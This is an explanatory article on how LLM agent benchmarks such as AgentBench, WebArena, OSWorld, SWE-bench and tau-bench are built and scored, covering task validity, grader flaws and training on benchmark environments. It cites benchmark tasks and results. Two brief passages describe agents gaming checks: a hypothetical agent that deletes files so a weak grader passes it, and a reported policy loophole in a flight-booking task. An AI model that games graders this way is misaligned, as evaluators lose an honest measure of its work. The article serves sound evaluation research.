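# How LLM agents are evaluated: goal success, plan efficiency and robustness in AgentBench and later benchmarks

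## What an agent evaluation consists of

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that takes actions. The system is usually a large language model, a program that reads and produces text, connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. An evaluator gives it a goal, lets it work through a number of steps and then checks the result. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Older language-model benchmarks mostly checked answers, but *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) defines an evaluation broadly enough to cover both answers and actions.

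*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests 29 language models on tasks in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database and a web shop. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes later benchmarks with much larger tasks. Each task contains a whole software project and takes tens or hundreds of tool calls, and grading may need a separate machine environment and a second language model. An evaluation has the same parts at either size, and AgentBench's Linux tasks are a convenient place to learn them because each task allows at most eight turns by default.

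### One episode, from instruction to verdict

One AgentBench task is "Recursively set all files in the directory to read-only, except those of mine." Liu and colleagues built the procedure that follows, but the people, files and commands are illustrative.

Suppose the directory is `/srv/reports`. Dana, who gives the instruction, owns `budget.txt`. A colleague, Lee, owns `plan.txt` and `archive/old.txt`. Each can edit their own files.

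Before the model receives any text, the evaluation software starts a container (a small isolated Linux system) and runs a script that creates the accounts and files. The software then opens a shell, the text interface for typing commands. The shell has administrator rights, so the task description has to specify that "mine" means Dana's.

The model gets a prompt containing the rules, a worked example in which an assistant counts the files in a directory, and the task. Under the rules, each turn consists of a short thought and exactly one action. The model can run commands, declare the job finished, or submit an answer to a question.

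On its first turn the model writes `ls -lR /srv/reports`, a command that lists every file with its owner and permissions. The surrounding code runs the command and returns the printed list. On the second turn the model writes

`find /srv/reports -type f ! -user dana -exec chmod a-w {} +`

which finds every file that does not belong to Dana and removes the permission to write to it. The shell prints nothing. On the third turn the model lists the directory again, and Lee's two files now show as read-only. On the fourth it declares the job finished.

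That declaration starts the grading. Each task comes with a list of checking scripts, f₁ to fₙ, which run in order. Script k receives the agent's submitted answer, o₀ (empty in this task), together with the outputs of the scripts before it:

oₖ = fₖ(o₀, o₁, …, oₖ₋₁)

The task counts as solved if and only if every script ends with exit code 0, the Unix convention for "no error". Two scripts would be enough here, one that fails if either of Lee's files is still writable and one that fails if the permissions on `budget.txt` have changed. Both end with 0, so the task counts as solved.

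### The names of the parts

The *model* is the language model itself, which has no memory between calls and can write commands but not run them. The *scaffold* is the code around the model that supplies the prompt, tools and memory and turns the model's text into actions. Even a simple scaffold can affect what the model does. In AgentBench, once a conversation grew past about 3,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the code kept the instruction, dropped the oldest turns after it and inserted a notice of how many messages were missing. The same model might have acted differently if the scaffold had summarized those turns instead.

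The *agent* is the model and the scaffold together. The *environment* is the system whose state the agent's actions change, in this case the container. An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the end of the interaction, and the *trajectory* is the record of everything the agent received and did during the episode. The *grader* is whatever scores the episode. Here it is a pair of scripts, but it can also be a test suite, a person or another language model.

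The *harness* is the software that starts episodes, calls the grader, counts costs and stores the records. AgentBench splits this work among three programs that communicate over a network. One gives access to the models, one runs the isolated environments, and a client between them assigns models to tasks and can resume an interrupted run.

These terms vary across the field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the maker of the Claude models, uses "trial" for episode, "transcript" for trajectory and "agent harness" for scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "harness" for the loop inside the agent that calls the model and runs its tools, and notes that some products apply the word to everything except the model. The practical distinction is that the scaffold is part of the agent being tested,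 while the harness is part of the test. Evaluation methods are not much more settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US standards agency call for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

### The formal description

AgentBench describes an agent task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. Its version has six elements, (S, A, T, R, U, O).

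| Symbol | Element | In the read-only task |
|---|---|---|
| S | State space | Every condition the container could be in: which files exist, who owns them, who may write to them |
| A | Action space | Any valid shell command, plus finishing or submitting an answer |
| T: S × A → S | Transition function | What Linux does with a command, such as removing write permission from `plan.txt` |
| R | Reward function | The checking scripts: 1 if all end with code 0, otherwise 0 |
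| U | Instruction space | The possible task instructions, of which Dana's request is one |
| O | Observation space | The text that the shell can print back |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never receives the state itself, only what its commands print, so finding information is part of the task. Until the first listing, nothing in the model's input indicates that `archive/old.txt` exists, and an agent that lists only the top level of the directory and changes the files it finds there will miss it.

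The trajectory has the form (u₀, a₀, u₁, a₁, …, uₖ, aₖ). The first entry, u₀, is the instruction, each later u is feedback from the environment, and each a is an action. At turn i the agent, which Liu and colleagues denote M, takes everything up to uᵢ (shortened if it is too long) and produces aᵢ. The environment moves from state sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) and prints uᵢ₊₁. In this task the reward comes once, at the end. With rewards of 0 or 1, the success rate over N tasks is simply the average reward:

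success rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

AgentBench has 144 Linux tasks in its test set. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 completed 42.4% of them, which corresponds to 61 successes and was the highest rate among the models they tested.

In this notation each action leads to exactly one next state, whereas the textbook version of the process allows several, each with a probability. The simplification does little harm for a shell in a sealed container. It fits less well on a live website, where a page can change between two identical clicks, or in a conversation with a simulated customer who may reply differently each time. The model can also add randomness, because it normally picks its words partly at random. Liu and colleagues suppressed this randomness by setting the model's temperature, the parameter that controls it, to zero.

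### Why marking an agent is harder than marking a test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two ways in which agent benchmarks differ from multiple-choice tests, where every system gets the same question and returns one letter, which is checked against a key. The set-up is complex, because it includes an environment and a set of tools as well as a question. The outcome is also unstructured, and may be free text, a program or a set of edited files. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agent evaluations from its best-practice document partly for such reasons, citing the extra questions of agent reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the isolated environment.

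The `find` command fulfills Dana's request, but so would a short Python program or two separate `chmod` commands. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on work on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, recommends tests that verify the outcome and leave the approach open. The agent's closing statement cannot replace such a test. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

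Even when a benchmark grades only the outcome, its designer must decide in advance what to check, such as whether the contents of Lee's files are intact and whether anything changed outside the directory. Unlike a multiple-choice answer, an agent's actions can have many side effects, and the grader will miss any that the designer did not think to check for.

A grader can also fail an agent for solving a task in an unexpected way. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight-booking task by using a loophole in the airline's written policy. The benchmark recorded a failure, although Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the intended solution. An airline might disagree about the loophole. Whoever writes the task has to decide whether to allow it, because the grader can only apply that decision.

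The agent's behaviour also determines whether there is anything to grade. Liu and colleagues sort the endings of episodes into five types. An episode can end normally, or it can end because the agent writes text in the wrong format, chooses an action that does not exist, exceeds the model's input limit, or runs out of turns. In the Linux environment, an average of 23.9% of episodes across all models ended because the turns ran out. An agent that made both of Lee's files read-only but then kept listing the directory until its turns ran out would fail, as would an agent that did nothing. This is defensible if stopping at the right moment is part of the skill, but the score does not distinguish the two cases. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that an agent on an airline benchmark often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, so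 about half its episodes were recorded as failures although no grader had examined them.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues reduce the soundness of an agent evaluation to two conditions. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Together they form a chain:

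ability ⇔ task solved ⇔ grader reports success

A break in either link leaves a score that no longer measures the ability.

Task validity fails if, for example, the set-up script opens the shell under Dana's own account, without administrator rights. Linux lets only a file's owner or an administrator change its permissions, so every attempt on Lee's files ends with "Operation not permitted". Even the most skilled agent fails, so we can't infer anything about an agent's skill from its failure. The "only if" half fails if the script creates Lee's files read-only from the start, because an agent can then pass by declaring the job finished on its first turn.

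Outcome validity would fail if the administrator rights were restored but the first checking script only searched for writable files belonging to Lee and exited with code 0 if it found none. An agent that deleted `plan.txt` and `old.txt` would pass because there would be no writable files left to find. A competent agent could still do the task properly, so the fault would lie in the check, which should also confirm that the files exist.

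A wrong verdict can often be corrected from the stored trajectory, which shows the deletion, but fixing a broken set-up means rebuilding it and running every agent again. Both problems occur in published benchmarks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures. They judged that 10.7% were correct work the grader had rejected and another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a machine with no battery.

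No task meets the "if and only if" standard exactly, because a capable agent sometimes slips and an incapable one is sometimes lucky, so the conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a benchmark's design. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualize scientific data, adopts both definitions and defends its task validity by labelling each task with the abilities it is meant to require. Such labels don't rule out a shortcut, which someone has to look for by trying to pass the task without the ability. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) also lists construct validity, which is whether the tasks represent the broader quality that the benchmark claims to measure. Dana's request could meet both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions and still be weak evidence of competence in system administration.

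### Goal, cost and repeatability

A benchmark can measure whether an agent reached the goal, what resources it used, and whether the result holds when someone repeats the run or changes the conditions. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* treats the success rate as the primary measure in most benchmarks, with efficiency and consistency as separate measures. The measures need to be separate because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

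The agent in the example took four turns. Without the two listing commands it would have needed only two, but it would have acted without seeing the files and stopped without confirming the change. Fewer steps are not always better, but readers still need to know how many steps the agent took and what they cost. Papers often omit this information. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of the eight well-known agent-benchmark papers in the sample disclosed the cost of running the models.

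If attempts are independent, an agent that solves a task on 75% of attempts will solve it three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Anthropic gives this calculation for customer-facing agents, whose users expect the same service every time. An evaluator could also test the agent under changed conditions, for example by rewording Dana's request or adding a file of Lee's with a space in its name, which breaks carelessly written shell commands. An agent that passes the original task on every run might still fail the changed version every time.

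AgentBench's overall score measures only task performance, and its formula has no term for cost. Liu and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, with the temperature set to zero.

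## AgentBench: eight environments and one overall score

The Linux tasks make up one of AgentBench's eight environments. The others are a database, a knowledge graph (a large network of facts), a card game, a set of puzzles, a simulated house, an online shop and recorded web pages. Liu and colleagues adapted the last three from existing datasets and built the other five for the benchmark. They kept the test set to 1,014 tasks so that a full run would need about 11,000 calls to a model, roughly as many as MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

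### What the agent does in each environment

| Environment | Example of a task | Test tasks | Expected turns | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Count the non-empty directories inside `/etc` | 144 | 8 | Success rate |
| Database | Find how many medals the United States won | 300 | 5 | Success rate |
| Knowledge graph | Find cyclones similar to Hurricane Marie that affected eastern North America | 150 | 15 | F1 |
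| Card game | Win a battle between two teams of four fish | 20 | 30 | Reward |
| Puzzles | Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | 50 | 25 | Game progress |
| Household | Clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop | 50 | 35 | Success rate |
| Web shopping | Buy a queen-size bedspread set in redwood for under $70 | 200 | 5 | Reward |
| Web browsing | Find a recent post with over 10,000 upvotes and upvote it | 100 | 10 | Step success rate |

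In the database environment, the agent writes SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For questions, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. For tasks that add or change data, the grader compares a hash of the resulting table (a short code computed from its contents) with the hash of a correctly modified table. The reported success rate is the average of the rates for questions, insertions and updates.

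The knowledge graph is Freebase, which holds over 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. This is too much to fit in a prompt, so the agent explores it through tools, such as one that lists the relations attached to a person or place. Every question needs at least five tool calls. The answer is a set of entities, and F1 combines the share of the agent's entities that are correct with the share of the correct entities the agent found.

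In the card game, the agent plays against a simple scripted opponent. Its reward is 0.7 times its win rate plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's health it destroyed, so the agent can earn some reward even when it loses. In the puzzles, GPT-3.5-Turbo acts as the host. It is given the explanation behind a strange story and answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". Game progress is the share of the story's key points that the agent uncovers. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also one of the models tested, so it played both roles in its own run.

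The household environment, ALFWorld, is a text simulation in which the agent picks from a list of permitted actions such as "go to cabinet 1". The shopping environment, WebShop, contains about a million real products, and the reward depends on how closely the agent's purchase matches the requested features, options and price.

Web browsing is the least realistic of the eight. AgentBench takes recordings of people carrying out tasks on websites from Mind2Web and replays the pages one at a time. A small language model narrows each page to ten candidate elements, and the agent chooses among them in multiple-choice questions. A step succeeds if the agent picks the same element and operation as the person. GPT-4's score of 29.0 therefore means 29% of its steps matched the recordings. Liu and colleagues report that even the best models had single-digit success rates on whole tasks.

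All eight measures run from 0 to 100, but only some give partial credit, so a 50 in the puzzles is not equivalent to a 50 in the household tasks. The protocol is more uniform. As in the Linux tasks, each model gets one run at temperature zero, a limited number of turns and usually a worked example, with no search over alternative plans and no separate stage for reviewing its mistakes. Liu and colleagues chose this simple setup because it was the cheapest and most common way to deploy an agent.

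### How eight results become one number

A plain average of the eight results would give too much influence to the environments with high scores. The models averaged 30.7 in web shopping but only 3.5 in the puzzles. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each result by the average that 27 models achieved in that environment in 2023, and then average the eight ratios:

overall score = (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + s₈/m₈) / 8

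Here s is the model's result in an environment and m is the 2023 average there. The last column of the table below, derived from the same formula, shows roughly how much the overall score rises when an agent fully solves one more task on which it would otherwise have scored zero.

| Environment | GPT-4's result | 2023 average | Ratio | Gain from one more solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 | 0.008 |
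| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 | 0.003 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 | 0.006 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 | 0.052 |
| Puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 | 0.071 |
| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 | 0.019 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 | 0.002 |
| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 | 0.011 |

The ratios add up to 32.06, and dividing by eight gives GPT-4's overall score of 4.01. The scaling sets the average of the 27 models from 2023 to 1, so GPT-4 scored about four times the average. The eight commercial models averaged 2.15, and the 19 open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.51.

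The formula stops web shopping from dominating, but it gives the puzzles a lot of influence. Solving one more of the 50 puzzles adds 2 points to the puzzle result, which raises the overall score by 2 / 3.5 / 8 = 0.071. One more correct database answer adds a third of a point to the database result, which raises the overall score by 0.333 / 13.0 / 8 = 0.0032. The puzzle therefore counts about 22 times as much, though the exact factor depends on the type of database task, because the database result averages three types. This difference arises because the puzzle test set is small and the models of 2023 were very bad at the puzzles, and nothing in the paper suggests that it was meant to reflect their importance.

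This can change which model comes out ahead. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B start from the same base model, but Vicuna's developers trained theirs on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Vicuna scores 0.93 overall and Llama 0.77, and Liu and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that high-quality training conversations make better agents. But Vicuna scored 8.0 on the puzzles and Llama 0.0. Without the puzzles, the average of the remaining seven ratios is 0.74 for Vicuna and 0.88 for Llama. Llama's lead depends on the 20 card games, where it scored 26.4 and Vicuna 0.1. Without the card games as well, Vicuna is ahead again, by 0.86 to 0.66. The conclusion may be right, but this comparison supports it only weakly, especially because such small test sets leave a wide margin of error.

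Liu and colleagues also fixed the divisors so that later scores would be comparable with earlier ones, and they used the same values when they later tested Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4. The values were already in their 2023 preprint, whose browsing test set had 177 tasks instead of 100. Fixed divisors do make scores comparable, but they also keep the weighting tied to the weaknesses of the models from which they were calculated. As models improve, the overall score therefore depends more and more on the puzzles. A model with a perfect result in every environment would score about 10.1, with 35% of that total coming from the 50 puzzles and 4% from the 200 shopping tasks.

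### How much of a low score was format

GPT-4 had the best result in six of the eight environments. The exceptions were web shopping, where GPT-3.5-Turbo led with 64.1, and the database, where GPT-4 scored 32.0, behind GPT-3.5-Turbo at 36.7 and Claude 3 Opus at 51.7. The table shows how episodes ended, which helps to explain results like these. The figures are Liu and colleagues' averages across models, in percent, and omit the few episodes that exceeded a model's input limit.

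| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit or repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
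| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

More than half the database episodes ended because the model's text did not fit the required pattern. The prompt warned that any such response would fail immediately. One task was to change the stadium capacity of a team called the Princeton Tigers. GPT-4 plainly knew most of what the task required. It explained how SQL's UPDATE statement works, gave a template with placeholders and correctly identified the table, the column and the new value. But it left out the "Action" label and never wrote the finished statement, so the episode ended.

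Updates also account for GPT-4's surprising loss to GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 succeeded on 32% of updates and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 66%, but GPT-4 did better on questions and insertions. When Liu and colleagues had Claude 2 re-annotate a small batch of the data, the update rates rose to 66% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They take the unchanged order of the two models as a sign that the original data was not biased, although GPT-4's rate more than doubled.

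The average database score was 13.0, and 37.9% of episodes ended normally, so about a third of those succeeded. If the episodes with format errors had succeeded at the same rate, the average would have been roughly 31. This estimate is too high, because weaker models made more of the errors. Invalid formats and invalid actions together ended 24.0% of episodes for open models and 10.6% for commercial ones. Still, the database score measured both knowledge of SQL and adherence to a text format, without separating them.

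Whether that is a flaw depends on how the result is used. A program that passes a model's output to a database needs output it can parse, and in 2023 a model that ignored the format was less useful. But as a measure of database skill, the test does not meet the task-validity condition, because an agent with the skill could still fail.

In the household environment, an episode ends normally only when the agent reaches the goal, so the share of normal endings (13.1%) almost equals the average success rate (13.0). Most of the other episodes ended with an invalid action, and one published transcript suggests that the software contributed to the confusion. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to find a bar of soap, clean it and put it on the countertop. It opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and wrote "examine cabinet 2". It received the reply that cabinet 1 was closed, opened cabinet 1 again and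 repeated the loop until the episode ended. Liu and colleagues had programmed the environment to replace invalid output with the most similar permitted action. An agent standing at cabinet 1 has to walk to cabinet 2 before examining it, so the software probably turned the command into "examine cabinet 1". GPT-3.5-Turbo should have noticed that something was wrong, but it never received a message that its command was invalid. GPT-4 completed the same task. It searched the cabinets, the sinks and the toilet, stated that there was no soap in the room, and then checked the countertop.

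The turn limits probably caused fewer failures than they appear to have. In the puzzles, reaching the limit does not count as a failure, because the agent keeps credit for the key points it has found. Elsewhere, more turns might not have helped much. Episodes that hit a limit lasted 25.5 turns on average, compared with about 8 for completed ones. In over 90% of the episodes that hit a limit, at least two of the agent's last ten responses were nearly identical. A higher limit would not fix such a loop. Running at temperature zero may have made loops more likely, since it removes the random variation that sometimes breaks them.

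The overall score does not account for efficiency or robustness, although Liu and colleagues counted turns and tokens. The median completed episode took 6 turns and 1,850 tokens.

### The function-calling version

In October 2025 Liu and colleagues released a new version, AgentBench FC. FC stands for function calling, in which a model names a tool and fills in its arguments in a structured form instead of writing free text that a program has to search for commands. AgentBench FC keeps five environments: the operating system, the database, the knowledge graph, the household and web shopping. It drops the card game, the puzzles and web browsing, but the old eight-environment version is still available.

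The release came with a training system from the same research group. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe that system in *AgentRL* and report task success rates for the five environments. They take the plain average of these rates, without the 2023 divisors. They run every test four times at a temperature of 0.8 and publish the spread.

These changes make comparisons between new and old results unreliable. GPT-4 scored 78.0 on household tasks in the original benchmark, while GPT-4o, a later model, scores 28.3 in the function-calling version. The later model is unlikely to be that much worse at these tasks. The interface and the prompt had changed, and the original gave each model a complete worked example of the same kind of task. The web shopping measure also changed, from a reward that gives credit for partial matches to a success rate.

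Function calling seems to have removed most of the format problem in the database environment. Without any special training, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, ended 95.7% of its database episodes normally, compared with the 2023 average of 37.9%. Its success rate was 48.4%, so most of its failures were wrong answers. In the household environment, however, the same model finished only 7% of its episodes and ran into a limit in 68%. In the case that Zhang and colleagues examine, it kept trying to act without using the required tool, and it searched cabinets when the object was on a countertop.

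### Training small models on the benchmark's environments

AgentRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. The model makes eight attempts at each task. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. An attempt that exceeds the turn or length limit scores −0.2, which discourages one of the most common failures from 2023. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group of eight and adjusts the model to favour the better ones.

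With five environments at once, those adjustments can differ greatly in size, and one environment can dominate the training, much as web shopping would have dominated a plain average in 2023. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues rescale the training signal within each environment to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also let an older copy of the model choose some of the actions, which makes the attempts more varied. In a test with the 14-billion-parameter model, the average success rate was 65.0% with both techniques, 60.7% without the older copy and 59.4% without the rescaling.

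The practice tasks are not the test tasks, but they come from the same environments, with the same tools and similar goals. ALFWorld and WebShop have official training sets. For the other three environments Zhang and colleagues generated tasks with commercial models, and they added an existing collection of database questions. (Leaked test answers are a separate problem, and these results do not depend on them.)

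The resulting AgentRL models scored higher than the leading commercial models of the time. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 70.4%, and the smallest, with 3 billion, reached 60.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 58.2% with its extended "thinking" mode, and GPT-5 averaged 52.2%. On Steel.dev's *AgentBench* leaderboard (2026), a third-party page last updated in April, AgentRL models hold the top five places and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is sixth with 58.9%.

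Three quarters of the 32-billion-parameter model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode comes from household tasks and web shopping, the two environments with official training sets. On Linux tasks the two models score nearly the same, at 51.7% and 51.0%, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model without this training, scores slightly higher than both at 53.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained five copies of Qwen2.5-14B, each on a single environment. The table compares their success rates with those of the untrained model, the copy trained on all five environments, and GPT-4o.

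| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 27.2 |
| Household only | 89.7 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 42.3 |
| Database only | 0.2 | 73.9 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 16.0 | 31.9 |
| Knowledge graph only | 4.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 40.3 | 19.5 | 38.8 |
| Operating system only | 5.7 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 | 30.2 |
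| Web shopping only | 0.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 | 60.3 | 37.8 |
| All five | 91.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 27.8 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on database tasks scores 73.9 on them and 0.2 on household tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that single-environment training fails to generalize. The untrained model's results complicate this conclusion a little. It scored only 8.7 on household tasks, so it had little ability to lose. On Linux tasks, database training raised the success rate from 26.0 to 43.1, slightly above that of the copy trained on Linux.

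All four models trained in other environments improved on Linux tasks, and all four got worse on household tasks. Training elsewhere also lowered results on knowledge graph tasks and mostly raised them on database tasks. Linux and database tasks may depend more on habits that are useful in many environments, such as calling a tool correctly and submitting an answer in time. The untrained model ran into a limit in 44% of its Linux episodes, so it had a lot of room to improve in this way. Household tasks may depend more on knowing the particular actions available and where objects tend to be.

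Training on all five environments together produced a single model that nearly equals the best specialist in each, with an average of 67.7 compared with 67.8 for the best five results combined. This is an achievement, since the environments could have interfered with one another, but it doesn't show that the model can handle an environment it wasn't trained on.

### Does the average measure general ability?

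In the table, the household specialist has a higher average than GPT-4o (42.3 to 39.6) only because it scores 89.7 in the household environment, since GPT-4o scores higher in the other four. A geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results, would put GPT-4o ahead by 38.2 to 35.1.

A better formula for the overall score does not help when a model has been trained in every environment. The 3-billion-parameter AgentRL model still beats Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode on the geometric mean, by 57.8 to 56.8, but few people would conclude that it is more capable in general. Its results are valid for the environments it was trained in, but no way of combining them can show how it performs elsewhere.

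Zhang and colleagues tested their 32-billion-parameter model on a benchmark that played no part in its training, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether a model can call external functions correctly in response to a user's request. After AgentRL training, the overall score rose from 59.9 to 61.4. Most of the gain came from tasks with several turns, which rose from 16.2 to 19.2, and one of the two groups of single-turn tasks did not improve. Zhang and colleagues present this as a step towards more general agents, but the gain is small compared with the 33.2 points that the same training added to the model's average in the five practice environments. BFCL is also not a very distant test, since it uses function calls, like the training.

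The average is more informative about a model that nobody has trained on these environments. Such a model has to deal with a shell, a knowledge graph and a kitchen using what it learned elsewhere, so doing well in all of them is some evidence of broader ability. GPT-4 was probably such a model in 2023, since most of the environments were new. Even then, the average could hide large differences between environments. Liu and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, scored much higher than Llama-2-13B at web shopping (43.8 against 25.3) but much lower at the card game (0.0 against 26.4). They suggest that shopping rewards following a fixed procedure, which the worked example supplies, while the game requires responding to an opponent.

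ALFWorld and WebShop are now standard training environments, so it has become harder to find a model that is new to them. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that succeeds on 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.6% of WebShop tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reaches 90.1% and 80.2%. AgentBench uses the same environments but has its own test sets. An ALFWorld result above 90% now suggests training on ALFWorld more than it suggests a capable agent. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a high score reflects practice or broader ability. A fairer test of generality would keep some environments out of training and report their results separately.

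## How tasks and environments are built

Anyone who builds an environment for agents has to decide where the tasks come from, what the agent can see and do, whether it works in a fixed copy of the world or the live one, whether a user takes part, and how to restore the starting state afterwards. Five widely used benchmarks differ on these points. WebArena uses copies of websites, and OSWorld uses desktop computers. SWE-bench uses problems programmers reported in real software projects, and GAIA uses questions that require the open web. τ-bench ("tau-bench") uses customer-service tasks with a simulated customer and a written policy.

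### Where the tasks come from

Some tasks come from work that people have already done. SWE-bench uses issues, which are problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version, has 500 issues from 12 Python projects, according to the overview *7 Benchmarks Revealing True Agentic AI Strengths*.

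Real issues still need checking before they can serve as tasks. The experiments in *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that agent software keeps, include six tasks derived from SWE-bench Verified. Each task's test had to fail on the original code, pass with the known fix, fail again once the fix was removed, and behave the same way without a network connection. The first condition rules out tasks that need no work, and the second rules out impossible ones.

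To choose which kinds of website to include in *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories. Annotators then explored copies of the sites and wrote requests that take more than one or two actions, adding constraints to make them less routine, as in "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one". Each request became a template with slots, so that the same sentence could name other sites. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks.

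*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a successor with its own set of copied applications, criticizes this method because it may make the tasks less diverse. Zhou and colleagues point out that two tasks from one template can require quite different steps. Even so, an agent that misunderstands a template will probably fail several of its tasks, so the 812 tasks provide less evidence than 812 independent tasks would.

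Both sources have gaps. GitHub issues reflect problems that people actually had, but a project without usable tests can't supply tasks. Annotators can write tasks about anything on the site, but those tasks may not match what real users want.

### What the agent can see and do

In WebArena, the agent receives the current page's address and content, along with a list of open tabs. The content can be HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. Each element in the tree has a number, so the agent can press the "Add to Cart" button by writing `click [1582]` instead of working out where the button is on the screen. This makes the task easier, so a high score with the tree is weak evidence that an agent could operate a program from screenshots alone.

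OSWorld tests that ability more directly, because the agent operates a whole desktop computer. The original has eight applications, and *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) expands it to 20 desktop environments. τ-bench is much narrower: the agent can exchange messages with the customer and call a short list of functions, such as one that looks up a reservation and one that books a flight. The short list makes grading easier because every change to the database goes through a known function.

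The tools also have to work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checks 34 tools that change data in four benchmarks and identifies seven defects. One telecom tool adds data to a phone line even when the line is suspended. In runs designed to isolate this defect, the grader rewarded the faulty behaviour and failed a repaired version of the tool. In a clinical benchmark, a tool reports that it has written to a patient's record, but the environment never writes anything. An agent cannot discover such faults from its instructions, and rerunning the benchmark reproduces them exactly.

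### Frozen copies and the live world

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's shop, forum, code-hosting site and store-management site from open-source software, and filled them with data sampled from real sites. They added a map, a copy of Wikipedia and user manuals. Everything runs on the evaluator's own machines. On live websites, agents can run into CAPTCHAs, and content can change without warning, so two agents tested a month apart may not face the same task.

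GAIA's designers wrote questions instead of building websites, and left the agent to find the answers with a browser, files and other tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set as ranging from simple lookups to problems that require several tools together. The agent has to deal with the real web, but a question can become harder, easier or impossible when somebody edits a page.

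Some of OSWorld's browser tasks use live websites, and the grader finds parts of a page by their position or label in the code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. They estimate that this lowered a leading open agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate holds only if the agent would have solved all 13 broken tasks, so it is best read as an upper limit.

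*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, warns that tasks relying on live online services can change in difficulty even after an audit. It proposes maintaining benchmarks continuously, as developers do with other software, instead of checking the tasks only once before release.

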